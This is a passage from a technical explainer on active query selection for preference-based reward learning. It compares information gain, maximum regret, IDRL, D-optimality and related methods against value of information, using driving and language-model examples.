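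They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order and without knowing which were which. Participants rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale and found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal also produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant in the driving and tossing tasks.

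At the end of those two tasks, the participants saw two trajectories, each optimised for the weights learned by one of the methods. They significantly preferred the trajectory based on information gain, so here better questions about the weights led to behaviour that people liked more. The study was small, and the participants had ranked the features beforehand to make their preferences more consistent, which a paid annotator would not normally do.

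### Information gain for neural networks

The calculation requires samples from the learner's beliefs about the reward's parameters. Drawing them is easy for four weights but hard for a neural network. Zhou and Biyik's networks have two layers of 64 units, so the connections between those layers alone are 4,096 parameters. A Gaussian distribution over that many parameters has a covariance matrix with almost 17 million entries.

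Their method, PreferenceEKF, represents uncertainty in only 200 directions, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries. To find these directions, it first trains the network briefly on eight comparisons and identifies the main directions in which the parameters move. It then maintains a Gaussian distribution over the space they define. After each answer, an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard tool in robotics for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, adjusts the distribution based on the gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice. The filter processes only the newest answer, while the rival methods retrain on everything collected so far. The learner can then draw any number of reward models from the distribution and use them to calculate the information gain of each query.

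Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks, including running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each learner had 60 queries, which a program answered wrongly roughly 5% to 15% of the time. PreferenceEKF ran about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and predicted held-out answers better.

Most of that advantage did not come from choosing the queries. Zhou and Biyik scored each method by how well it predicted answers over the whole run. Compared with random queries, information gain raised the ensemble's score by 0.12 but PreferenceEKF's by only 0.01, which could be due to chance (p = 0.077). When both used information gain, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05. On these averages, PreferenceEKF with random queries also beat the ensemble with chosen ones.

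When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowd workers instead of from a program, no method did better with information gain than with random queries. They suggest this is because the workers had different preferences, and a single Gaussian is best suited to one person's preferences.

Policies trained on the learned rewards all performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level of policies trained on the true reward, even though the reward models differed clearly in how well they predicted answers. Improving a reward model's predictions doesn't help if the policy is already close to the best one.

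### A weight that doesn't affect the best drive

The simplest way for this to happen is for all the best options to score the same on some feature. Suppose the car is approaching a slower vehicle and can either overtake it or follow it. To keep the numbers small, the reward has three features:

| Drive | Speed | Distance | Lane-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Follow | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

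The weight on distance is 1. The weight on speed is either 0.4 or 1.6, and the weight on lane-keeping is either 0.5 or 2.5, with even odds for each and no connection between them. The value of overtaking minus the value of following is

0.5 × (speed weight) − 0.5

which is −0.3 or +0.3. The weight on lane-keeping cancels out because both drives score 0.8 on that feature.

One question the learner can choose is "overtake or follow?", which reveals the weight on speed if the annotator makes no mistakes. Another is the "lane question", which compares two clips of a car at the same speed. In the first, the car keeps its distance but drifts out of its lane (distance 0.9, lane-keeping 0.4). In the second, it stays in its lane but gets too close (distance 0.3, lane-keeping 0.8). The annotator prefers the second clip only if the weight on lane-keeping is 2.5, so the answer reveals that weight.

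| Query | Volume removed | Information gain about the weights | Information about which drive is better | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Lane question | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| "Overtake or follow?" | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.15 |

Volume removal ranks all three queries equally. Information gain rules out the query with identical clips but ranks the other two equally, so a learner using it might ask the lane question first. With more features like lane-keeping, the learner could ask many such questions before reaching the one that affects how it drives.

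### Asking about the costliest mistake

Wilde and colleagues looked for this effect in the driving simulation by drawing 3,000 random weight vectors. For each one, they measured how far it was from a passenger's true weights (the *weight error*) and how much worse the resulting drive was by the passenger's own standards (the *path error*). The weight errors were spread evenly over the whole range, but the path errors clustered around a few values, so many different weights produced almost the same drive.

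Their method considers only drives that are best for some plausible weights. For each pair of weight vectors w and w′, it takes the best drive for each and calculates

score = P(w) × P(w′) × [regret of w's drive if w′ is true + regret of w′'s drive if w is true]

The learner shows the annotator the pair of drives with the highest score. In the driving tests, Wilde and colleagues measured regret as the share of the best possible reward that the passenger would lose. They drew 200 weight vectors and found the best drive for each, which gave 40,000 ordered pairs of drives to choose from.

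They compared this *maximum-regret* method with information gain on the driving task, a version of it with more features, and a task where a mobile robot crossed a space with 18 areas that the user wanted it to seek or avoid. Each test had 200 runs of ten queries with simulated users.

| Task | Path error with information gain | Path error with maximum regret | Average chance of a correct answer (information gain / maximum regret) |
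|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | Slightly lower in the last two queries | Lower from about query 2 to query 8 | 0.84 / 0.94 |
| Driving, more features | Median about 0.05 after query 10 | Mean and median close to 0 by query 8 | 0.92 / 0.96 |
| Mobile robot, 19 weights | Mean about 0.15 after query 8 | Mean about 0.05 after query 5 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

On the original driving task, information gain learned the reward weights more accurately than maximum regret, but the cars drove equally well with either method. On the larger tasks, both methods learned the weights poorly, but maximum regret still found nearly the best behaviour in most runs, because doing so did not require learning most of the weights.

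The maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer on the two driving tasks, although the score has no term for the annotator's uncertainty. When the regret between two drives is high, the annotator values them very differently, so the choice is usually clear. Wilde and colleagues left testing this with real users to later work.

How close the score comes to VOI can be worked out for two possible passengers. Suppose the passenger is nervous with probability p and otherwise in a hurry. Driving fast loses a if the passenger is nervous, and driving slowly loses b if they are in a hurry. Without asking, the car should choose whichever speed has the lower expected loss. An error-free answer removes that loss, so

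VOI = the smaller of pa and (1 − p)b

If regret is measured as a difference in reward, the maximum-regret score is

p(1 − p)(a + b) = (1 − p) × [pa] + p × [(1 − p)b]

This is a weighted average of the same two expected losses. The score is therefore never below the VOI, and it can be far above it when one loss is much larger than the other. For a passenger who is equally likely to be nervous or in a hurry:

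| | Loss from driving fast (a) | Loss from driving slowly (b) | Maximum-regret score | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large loss | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| Two moderate losses | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The score ranks the first question higher, although the second is worth four times as much. This is because the score counts the large loss in the first case, even though the car can avoid that loss without asking, by driving slowly.

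### Separating the policies that might be best

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, keep information gain but change what the information is about. Their method, IDRL, starts with a set of candidate policies. The learner produces each candidate by drawing a reward function from its beliefs and training a policy for it, so each candidate is the best policy under some reward that is still plausible.

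Let G(π) be the total reward that the learner expects from policy π, which is uncertain because the reward is. IDRL then chooses a query in two steps:

1. Find the two candidates π₁ and π₂ with the greatest uncertainty about G(π₁) − G(π₂).
2. Ask the query whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

If the beliefs are Gaussian, the first step finds the difference with the largest variance, and the second finds the query that leaves the least variance in that difference.

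Lindner and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that collects food for someone and can make only four moves. One plausible route passes a cherry and an apple, and another passes the same cherry and some corn. The cherry adds the same value to both routes, and neither route reaches a pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. A learner designed to estimate the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

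IDRL can use any kind of query, including ratings of single states or clips, while the maximum-regret method can only compare complete trajectories that are each best under some reward. Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL against information gain and maximum regret on the driving task. IDRL found a better policy with fewer queries, but its advantage over information gain was small. The reward has only four weights, so a method that tries to learn all of them soon has enough information to drive well.

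The advantage was much larger when most of the reward function was irrelevant. In a second test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated clips of its behaviour. The table gives the regret of the final policy after 20 ratings:

| How the learner chose queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
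| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Information gain did no better than random choice here, because it spread its queries over the whole corridor. IDRL first queried clips near the start, then clips further along as the robot learned to travel.

The better queries required much more computation. With 20 updates, IDRL took about 40 hours per run, while the simpler methods took two or three. When the answers come from an expert who charges by the hour, asking fewer questions could easily save enough to justify 40 hours of computing. Christiano and colleagues could have paid crowd workers 0.7 cents an answer, and at that price it would usually be cheaper to ask more questions.

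Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural-network reward models and tested it on eight standard robotics tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. On average it learned good policies faster than information gain or random choice, but in some tasks it did no better, and in a few it did worse than random choice.

IDRL is closer to VOI than information gain is because it ignores any part of the reward that affects all the candidate policies equally. Lindner and colleagues considered seeking information about which policy is best, but rejected this partly because it hardly matters which of several nearly equal policies is best. VOI also places little value on distinguishing between such policies.

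But resolving a large uncertainty about the difference between two policies isn't always worthwhile. If one policy leads another by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, learning the exact difference is worth only 0.017, because the weaker policy has just a 2% chance of being better. If two policies are level on average, with a standard deviation of 1, learning the difference is worth 0.40. IDRL would still pick the first pair, because its variance is four times as large. This should happen rarely with a small set of candidates, since the set would seldom include a policy with a 2% chance of being best.

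### A manoeuvre missing from the candidates

A question can also seem worthless because the policy its answer would favour isn't among the learner's candidates. In the overtaking example, suppose the car can also pass the other vehicle at a greater distance by straying out of its lane. This "wide pass" scores 1.0 for speed, 1.0 for distance and 0.4 for lane-keeping.

All three drives have the same expected value before any question. If the weight on lane-keeping is 0.5, the wide pass becomes the best choice, with an expected value 0.4 higher than either of the other two. The lane question therefore has a VOI of 0.2, while "overtake or follow?" still has a VOI of 0.15. A learner whose candidates include only overtaking and following would value the lane question at zero and never ask it, even though it is the most valuable question available.

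Information gain doesn't have this problem because it uses no candidates. It would eventually select a question about lane-keeping, and a search for the best drive under the learned weights would then find the wide pass. A learner that aims directly at the best behaviour needs fewer questions when its candidates are good, but can miss something important when they are not.

In the corridor experiments, when Lindner and colleagues set the candidates once and never updated them, the swimming robot's regret was about three times as high as with 20 updates, and the four-legged robot's was more than five times as high. Even so, both results were better than those from information gain, which uses no candidates. Maximum-regret learning depends on its sampled drives in the same way. In the driving simulation, the standard optimiser sometimes returned drives that were not the best for the given weights,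 so Wilde and colleagues compared each result with a stored collection and used a stored drive if it scored higher.

### A different road

A question that has no value on one road may be useful on another. Suppose the learner has found that the weight on speed is 1.6, so it overtakes. It then reaches a narrower road where the wide pass isn't possible and overtaking means crossing a line, which lowers the lane-keeping value for overtaking from 0.8 to 0.6. The reward for overtaking now exceeds the reward for following by 0.3 − 0.2 × (lane-keeping weight), which is +0.2 if the weight is 0.5 and −0.2 if it is 2.5. The lane question had no value on the first road when these were the only two drives, but here it has a VOI of 0.1.

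Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL to find a good policy in one environment, and they acknowledge that it might not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises to others. The learner needs fewer questions because it ignores some parts of the reward, but those parts may matter in other environments.

Learning the weights approximately doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new scene either. For 40 simulated passengers, Wilde and colleagues took 200 estimates of each one's weights and measured each estimate's weight error and its path error in the original driving scene. They also measured its path error in five new scenes where the other car started from a different position. Path error in the new scenes correlated at 0.92 with path error in the original scene, but at only 0.28 with weight error. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

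The new scenes were quite similar to the original, though. The mobile robot faced a larger change because it had to travel between different points, which took it through different areas. Neither error predicted how well the robot would do. For example, a weight on avoiding the loading bay can't affect the robot's route until the robot has a reason to go near the bay.

### Learning the reward only as far as it matters

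Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developer specify which differences between reward functions matter. The developer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two reward functions are alike in the relevant way. The learner then asks the query that is expected to leave the remaining plausible reward functions as alike as possible:

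score(Q) = Σ E[P(y | Q, w) × P(y | Q, w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(y | Q)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and the average runs over pairs of reward functions drawn from the learner's current beliefs. A pair gets more weight if both reward functions make the answer likely. The score therefore equals the average similarity after the answer, without the learner having to draw new samples for every possible answer. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case, in which f rewards certainty about the parameters themselves.

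In the overtaking example, let f be 0 if two reward functions have the same best drive and −1 if they don't. On the first road, where the car can only overtake or follow, two randomly drawn reward functions disagree half the time, so the score is −0.5. The lane question leaves the score unchanged, while "overtake or follow?" raises it to 0. If f instead compares the best drives on the narrow road, the score starts at −0.375 and either question raises it to −0.25. A developer who knows the car will use the narrow road can therefore make the learner ask about lane-keeping before the car gets there.

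Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. One compares the answers two reward functions imply for a set of preference queries, and another compares the rankings they imply for a set of trajectories. The third uses EPIC, an existing measure of distance between reward functions that ignores differences that can't change the best policy. None of these requires the learner to train a policy for every sampled reward. Maximum regret does, and they consider this its main practical problem.

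They did not use the driving task. Each of their tests instead collected answers in one setting and evaluated the learned reward in another:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- A simulated robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon, and a different model of arm then had to use the reward.
- A reward for the quality of writing, learned from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, had to apply to comments on a philosophy forum.

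In all three, the new method produced rewards that transferred better than those from information gain, by up to 85% on the chosen measure. The version of f that matched the measure usually did best, but on the Reddit data the version based on answering queries eventually did best on the measure based on rankings too.

A program supplied the answers in every test. In the Reddit test, it used 50 random sets of weights on features such as readability and sentiment. Ellis and colleagues judged success by the same kinds of similarity that their method optimises. The results show that a learner can choose questions that improve the similarity it will be judged by. How much better the robot arm would feed people remains unknown, because Ellis and colleagues did not measure how well a policy trained on the rewards would perform.

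The method also needs examples from the setting where the developer will use the reward. If the queries or trajectories in f don't represent that setting, the learner will ignore things that matter there, just as IDRL does when a candidate is missing.

The method would come close to VOI if f(w, w′) were minus the regret of acting on w when w′ is true, averaged with the reverse case. The best query would then be the one after which a learner that picked a plausible reward at random and acted on it would do best. VOI assumes a better decision maker, who weighs all the plausible rewards before acting. Ellis and colleagues did not test this f, and it would require the computation they wanted to avoid, which is finding the best policy for every reward function the learner samples.

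## Choosing comparisons to make a language-model reward model accurate

It was quick to check in the driving simulation whether a better estimate of the reward led to better behaviour, but for a language model this takes a round of reinforcement learning. Many researchers have therefore chosen comparisons to improve the reward model's accuracy, which they can measure sooner. They usually test how well the model predicts annotators' choices on pairs outside its training data.

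Accuracy is a reasonable target for a developer who will use one reward model for several decisions and doesn't yet know all of them. But it counts every pair equally, so misranking two almost equally good answers lowers accuracy as much as ranking a dangerous answer above a safe one. VOI instead weights each mistake by how much worse it makes the developer's decisions.

### An ensemble grown from one language model

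In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) applied the ensemble method from the Atari experiments to text. Their task was judging summaries, for which earlier researchers had used up to 100,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, that is more than four years of full-time work.

They started from a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. For each member of the ensemble, they copied this model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a score, and fine-tuned the whole copy. They trained each member on its own random half of the comparisons so that the members would differ more.

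The learner had a pool of 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already compared, and could reveal 4,096 of the answers. For each one, it drew 16 pairs at random and picked one of them. Gleave and Irving tested three ways of picking:

- the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, known as *uncertainty sampling*
- the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble, as Christiano and colleagues had done
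- the pair with the highest reward according to one randomly chosen member

Over five runs, none of them did significantly better than choosing pairs at random.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed to know the true probability of each answer, which they couldn't get from human choices. They trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an artificial annotator. They then trained ensembles on part of its answers and checked whether the members disagreed most where their predictions were furthest from the annotator's true probabilities. The rank correlation was only 0.25 with three members, and the highest was 0.36, with 42 members. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

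Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. Each fine-tuned copy stays close to the same pretrained model, so it needs few comparisons, but the copies also tend to make the same mistakes. The Atari reward models had no common starting point. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller language models, or using ensembles with thousands of members.

Uncertainty sampling doesn't use the ensemble's disagreement, so it must have failed for another reason. Some pairs of summaries are much harder to judge than others, and a prediction near 50% may only mean that annotators are split. Gleave and Irving thought the model's uncertainty often came more from this randomness than from what it could still learn.

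They tested only one fairly narrow task, and the learner had to choose from existing pairs instead of writing more informative ones. But poor uncertainty estimates would also undermine a method that calculated VOI exactly, because VOI is an average over the learner's own beliefs.

### Too many questions about the same posts

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason for the failure. Developers of language models send out comparisons in large batches and retrain only after a batch comes back. Information gain, the criterion from the driving experiments, scores each pair as if it were the only one. Near-copies of a high-scoring pair also score highly, so a batch of the highest-scoring pairs contains the same question many times. In the paper's experiments, only about 70% of the prompts in such a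 batch were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score:

score = information gain about the reward model + β × spread of the chosen prompts

The second term, weighted by β, is larger for prompts that are farther from those already chosen, as measured in the language model's internal representation. While the learner fills a batch, each pair's information gain stays fixed, and the second term changes after every choice but is quick to update. The method therefore avoids the compute-intensive calculation of how informative a whole batch would be.

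Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit data and an ensemble of small networks on top of one 7-billion-parameter language model, which they left unchanged. Choosing comparisons by information gain alone was no better than choosing at random on Reddit summaries, in line with Gleave and Irving's result. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer comparisons than random choice to predict preferences equally well on Reddit, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. BAL-PM's saving on Reddit was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, and information gain alone still didn't help.

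Repetition may not fully explain the earlier failure. Gleave and Irving's learner chose each pair from a fresh random sample of 16, which should have limited repetition. But the two explanations are compatible.

Saving a third of the comparisons probably corresponds to only a small difference in accuracy. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite an estimate that doubling this Reddit dataset raised accuracy by 1.1%. At that rate, 50% more comparisons would raise it by about 0.6%. Shen and colleagues also tested a simpler form of diversity, choosing pairs whose two answers were dissimilar. This often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

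Diverse comparisons aren't necessarily valuable either. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly for diversity if they lie far apart in the representation. If users never send such prompts, comparing answers to them has no value.

### How much one comparison adds

BAL-PM needs a separate term for diversity, and somebody has to choose its weight. An older criterion from statistics combines uncertainty and diversity in one formula. It uses *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a set of observations can determine a model's parameters.

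Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the driving simulation. For each pair i, let x be the list of differences between the features of the two outputs, and let p be the probability that the annotator prefers the first one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information about the weights is

I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × xᵢxᵢᵀ

The outer product xxᵀ is a square table of the products of every two entries in x. It is large in the directions where the outputs differ. If the outputs have identical features, it is zero and the answer contributes nothing.

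The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It falls quickly once the annotator's choice becomes predictable:

| Probability of preferring the first output | Lead in score | p(1 − p) | Answers needed to match one answer at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 25 |

The last column assumes equally large feature differences. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025; first released as *Reviving The Classics*) compares a predictable pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. The result reveals little about how good either player is.

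To choose a batch, the learner has to reduce the table I to a single number. *D-optimality* uses its determinant, or the logarithm of the determinant, which gives the same ranking. With enough data, the inverse of I approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so raising the determinant shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights.

For example, suppose there are two features, and earlier answers have provided 10 units of information about the first weight and 1 about the second. The determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. The learner can choose between two pairs:

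- In one pair, the outputs differ by 1 in the first feature, and p is 0.5. Asking about it raises the determinant to 10.25 × 1 = 10.25.
- In the other pair, the outputs differ by 1 in the second feature, and p is 0.9. Asking about it raises the determinant to 10 × 1.09 = 10.9.

The learner asks about the more predictable pair because it has less information about the second weight. Maximizing the determinant also discourages repeated questions about the same feature. If the learner starts with 1 unit of information on each weight, two questions at p = 0.5 about the same feature raise the determinant from 1 to 1.5, while one question about each feature raises it to 1.5625.

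The last layer of a neural-network reward model computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Shen and colleagues treat those outputs as if they were fixed features when choosing pairs, then retrain the whole network on the answers. Their networks had 64 of these features, so the table was only 64 by 64.

If beliefs about the weights are Gaussian, a larger determinant also means lower entropy, so D-optimality that counts earlier answers approximates information gain about the last layer. It is much faster to calculate, but like information gain, it measures how much the learner knows about the weights, whether or not they affect a decision.

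Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, review these criteria as well as the variance of the difference between two scores, the entropy of the predicted answer, and information gain. They caution that Fisher-information methods often rely on local approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how well these approximations work for deep networks.

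Some methods choose the annotator as well as the pair. In the usual model, a reliability β multiplies the lead inside the logistic function, so an answer contributes Fisher information of β²p(1 − p) times the outer product. If one output leads by 2, an annotator with β = 1 picks it 88% of the time and the factor is 0.105. An annotator with β = 2 picks it 98% of the time, but the factor is 0.071. The less reliable annotator provides more information because their occasional mistakes help show how large the lead is. A developer who only wants to know which output is better should ask the more reliable one.

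### Tests with an artificial annotator

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using Anthropic's public datasets of helpful and harmless conversations. Three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B, generated the answers. In each round, the learner considered answers to 500 prompts and selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. An existing reward model labeled the selected pairs in place of people.

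They measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good the answer it ranked highest was. They took the true ranking and quality from the same reward model that annotated the comparisons.

The two versions of D-optimality, with and without counting earlier answers, did best with all three language models and on both datasets. Their results also varied less between runs than those of the alternatives, which included choosing pairs near 50%, choosing pairs with the largest predicted gap, and a version of information gain designed for batches. Both D-optimal methods learned more from the same number of comparisons in small batches than in large ones. Retraining on 10,000 comparisons took only a few minutes, so a developer can update the reward model often.

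Shen and colleagues then allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. This improved learning in most cases for every method, and most of all for choosing pairs near 50%. That method may have had more to gain because equally scored answers to the same prompt are often much alike, while equally scored answers to different prompts can have very different features.

Real annotators might not produce the same improvement. A reward model puts every answer on one scale, so it can always rank a recipe against a piece of tax advice, while a person may have no consistent preference between them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-prompt comparison assumes a single scale, and that a reward learned on some prompts may not transfer to others.

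Part of the information from a cross-prompt comparison is also irrelevant to the decision. If all the answers to one prompt score 2 points higher than all the answers to another, knowing this doesn't help a developer choose between two answers to the same prompt. Cross-prompt comparisons are valuable only for the information they give about features that vary between answers to the same prompt.

### Asking until the winner is clear

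In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object to D-optimality and to *G-optimality*, which minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's lead. Both aim to narrow the confidence intervals around the leads without considering where the intervals lie.

Suppose the first output's estimated reward lead is 3, give or take 2, in one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.5, in another. G-optimality would prioritize reducing uncertainty about the first pair because its interval is wider. But that whole interval is above zero, so it is already clear which output is better, while in the second pair either output could be better.

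Zhao and Jun's goal is to predict the preferred output correctly in every pair, with high probability and as few answers as possible. They propose two algorithms. The simpler one is greedy. It gives each pair a *remaining uncertainty*,

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − size of the estimated lead

and asks about the pair with the highest value. In the example this is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second. A negative value means that the winner is clear.

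They illustrate the advantage with d pairs that share no features, so an answer about one gives no information about the others. The lead is 1 in all but one of the pairs, and a small number ε in the last. A G-optimal learner asks about all the pairs almost equally often and needs on the order of d/ε² answers. The greedy learner stops asking about each easy pair once its winner is clear, and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the G-optimal learner needs 10,000 answers and the greedy learner needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

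Zhao and Jun's other algorithm works in rounds and has a statistical guarantee. After a warm-up, it calculates how to divide the next round of questions among the pairs, collects the answers, and drops every pair whose estimated lead exceeds a threshold. The threshold halves each round, so the easy pairs drop out early. At the end, the algorithm collects new answers to the whole list of chosen questions and trains the final reward model on them, because the guarantee requires questions that don't depend on the answers used in training. The warm-up requires a lower bound on how random the annotator's choices are, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

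The number of answers it needs depends mainly on

ρ\* = min over λ of max over pairs of xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x / (lead)²

Here λ is the share of questions given to each pair, and H(λ) is the Fisher information per question under those shares. The numerator measures how uncertain the pair's lead would be. The shares are chosen to make the hardest pair to settle as easy as possible. If the uncertainty stays the same, halving the smallest lead quadruples the number of answers needed. The full bound multiplies ρ\* by a constant and logarithmic factors, and adds terms for the warm-up and for keeping the confidence intervals valid.

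Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, so they didn't improve when the pairs were easy. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit for any method with the same kind of guarantee. If no lead exceeds 2.2, so that the annotator is at most 90% predictable, ρ\* is at most 1.4 times the corresponding quantity in that limit. If leads go up to 4.6, or 99% predictability, ρ\* is at most 12.6 times that quantity. The leading term is therefore close to the best possible when annotators are fairly unpredictable, but the guarantee is looser when some choices are obvious.

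### Results on human choices

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy algorithm on Anthropic's conversations with the original human choices. They left a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, and Zhao and Jun averaged the results over 50 runs.

The greedy algorithm predicted held-out choices consistently better than random selection, uncertainty sampling, a G-optimal method, D-optimality and a method designed for pairs that arrive one at a time. D-optimality did well early but later improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The greedy score has a term for each of these strengths, rising with the width of the interval and falling with the size of the estimated lead.

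They then used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, which had not supplied the training labels, judged the chosen answers. Both favoured the answers chosen after training on the greedy algorithm's comparisons over those from all five alternatives, with either few or many comparisons. Some of the differences could be due to chance, and the advantage over D-optimality was smaller than over the one-at-a-time method.

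The algorithm with the guarantee was tested only on artificial data, with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. At both about 10,000 and about 20,000 answers, it had settled the winner in more pairs than any alternative. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it asked about the hard pairs, whose features differed from those of the easy pairs, so it learned little about the easy ones. The test again counted the winners settled, regardless of how much each one mattered.

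### What a near-tie is worth

Like volume removal in the driving simulation, uncertainty sampling and the factor p(1 − p) favour any pair with a predicted preference probability of 50%, even if it is already clear that the two outputs are about equally good. Comparing such a pair is worth little to someone choosing between the outputs.

Suppose a developer has to give a user one of two answers, and each answer's score measures its value. The table compares a pair of answers that almost certainly have nearly equal scores, a pair whose scores are very uncertain, and a pair in which the answer with the higher estimated score is probably better but could be much worse, for example because it contains a dangerous error.

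| | Known near-tie | Open question | Unlikely but serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible leads of the first answer | 0.1 or −0.1, at even odds | 2 or −2, at even odds | 3 with probability 0.95, −6 with probability 0.05 |
| p(1 − p) at the average lead | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Rise in the log-determinant, counting past answers | 0.0025 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Information gain | 0.002 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.19 bits |
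| VOI of one answer | 0.0025 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

The known near-tie scores as high on p(1 − p) as the open pair and more than three times as high as the third pair, but its VOI is about 65 times lower than the third pair's. This is because the user loses only 0.1 if the developer gives the wrong answer in a near-tie, and a single comparison is barely more reliable than chance.

D-optimality corrects the order if it includes past answers, because it then multiplies p(1 − p) by the remaining uncertainty about the lead. Information gain also gives the right order. The problem is therefore greatest for uncertainty sampling and for versions of D-optimality that use only the new batch.

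Zhao and Jun's greedy rule can make the opposite mistake with the third pair. At 95% confidence, the learner could treat the first answer as the winner and stop asking, even though giving that answer has an expected loss of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. The rule would have the learner keep asking about the near-tie, where the expected loss is 0.05.

Their example with 100 pairs raises the same problem. The greedy learner spends about half of its 200 answers on the pair with a lead of 0.1. A developer who guessed the winner of that pair would lose 0.05 on average, so those 100 answers are worth at most 0.0005 each. Closer pairs take more answers to resolve, and resolving them gains less. With a lead of 0.01, the pair would take 10,000 answers, worth at most 0.0000005 each.

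Zhao and Jun think a reward model should capture the relative quality of all the answers, so they reject a measure based on regret. Regret is how far the reward model's chosen answer falls short of the best one, and earlier researchers used its largest value across prompts. Zhao and Jun object that this ignores every prompt except the worst, and that a reward model could pick the best of three answers while confusing the other two.

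That matters if the developer uses the scores for training. In the standard theory, which Liu, Shi and Sun set out, the ideal trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/τ), where τ controls how far the policy may move from the original model. The scores of second-best answers therefore affect how often the policy produces them. But this gives the developer little reason to resolve near-ties. If τ is 1 and two answers were equally likely before training, a lead of 0.1 makes the better one about 1.1 times as likely as the other. If the scores wrongly give that lead to the worse answer, the better one is about 0.9 times as likely, which matters little because the two answers are almost equally good.

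A stronger argument for examining near-ties is that scores may not measure an output's value. In the Bradley-Terry model, equal scores mean only that annotators pick each output half the time. If half of them overlook a wrong dosage in a medical answer, the pair looks like a tie although one answer is dangerous. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would confirm the tie. The developer would need to ask someone who can spot the error, and none of these criteria would identify that need.

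Information gain and D-optimality can also favour comparing two poor answers to a prompt when a third is clearly better. As with "C or R?", the result can't change which answer the developer gives. The reward model could still learn something useful about other prompts from it, but neither criterion measures whether it would.

Zhao and Jun say it is still an open question how a reward model's performance affects the language model trained with it. As future work, they propose a criterion that aims directly at the goal of the whole training process. Melo and colleagues also left testing their reward models in language-model training to later work.

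## Choosing comparisons by the language model they produce

Most developers want an accurate reward model only as a step towards a better language model. Since 2025, several groups have studied how comparisons affect the language model. Each test takes a full training run, so they compare rules for choosing pairs instead of estimating the value of each pair. Researchers have also examined whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better language model, a question that Zhao and Jun left open.

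### Accurate reward models can train slowly

It may not, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The reason lies in how reinforcement learning uses the scores. *Policy gradient* methods, the usual choice for language models, sample answers from the current policy and make those that score above average more likely. If each answer had its own adjustable parameter, training would push that parameter by

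push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the policy gives answers A and B half the time each and almost never gives a third answer, C, which is gibberish. A is truly the best and C the worst. Two reward models score the answers on a scale from −1 to 1:

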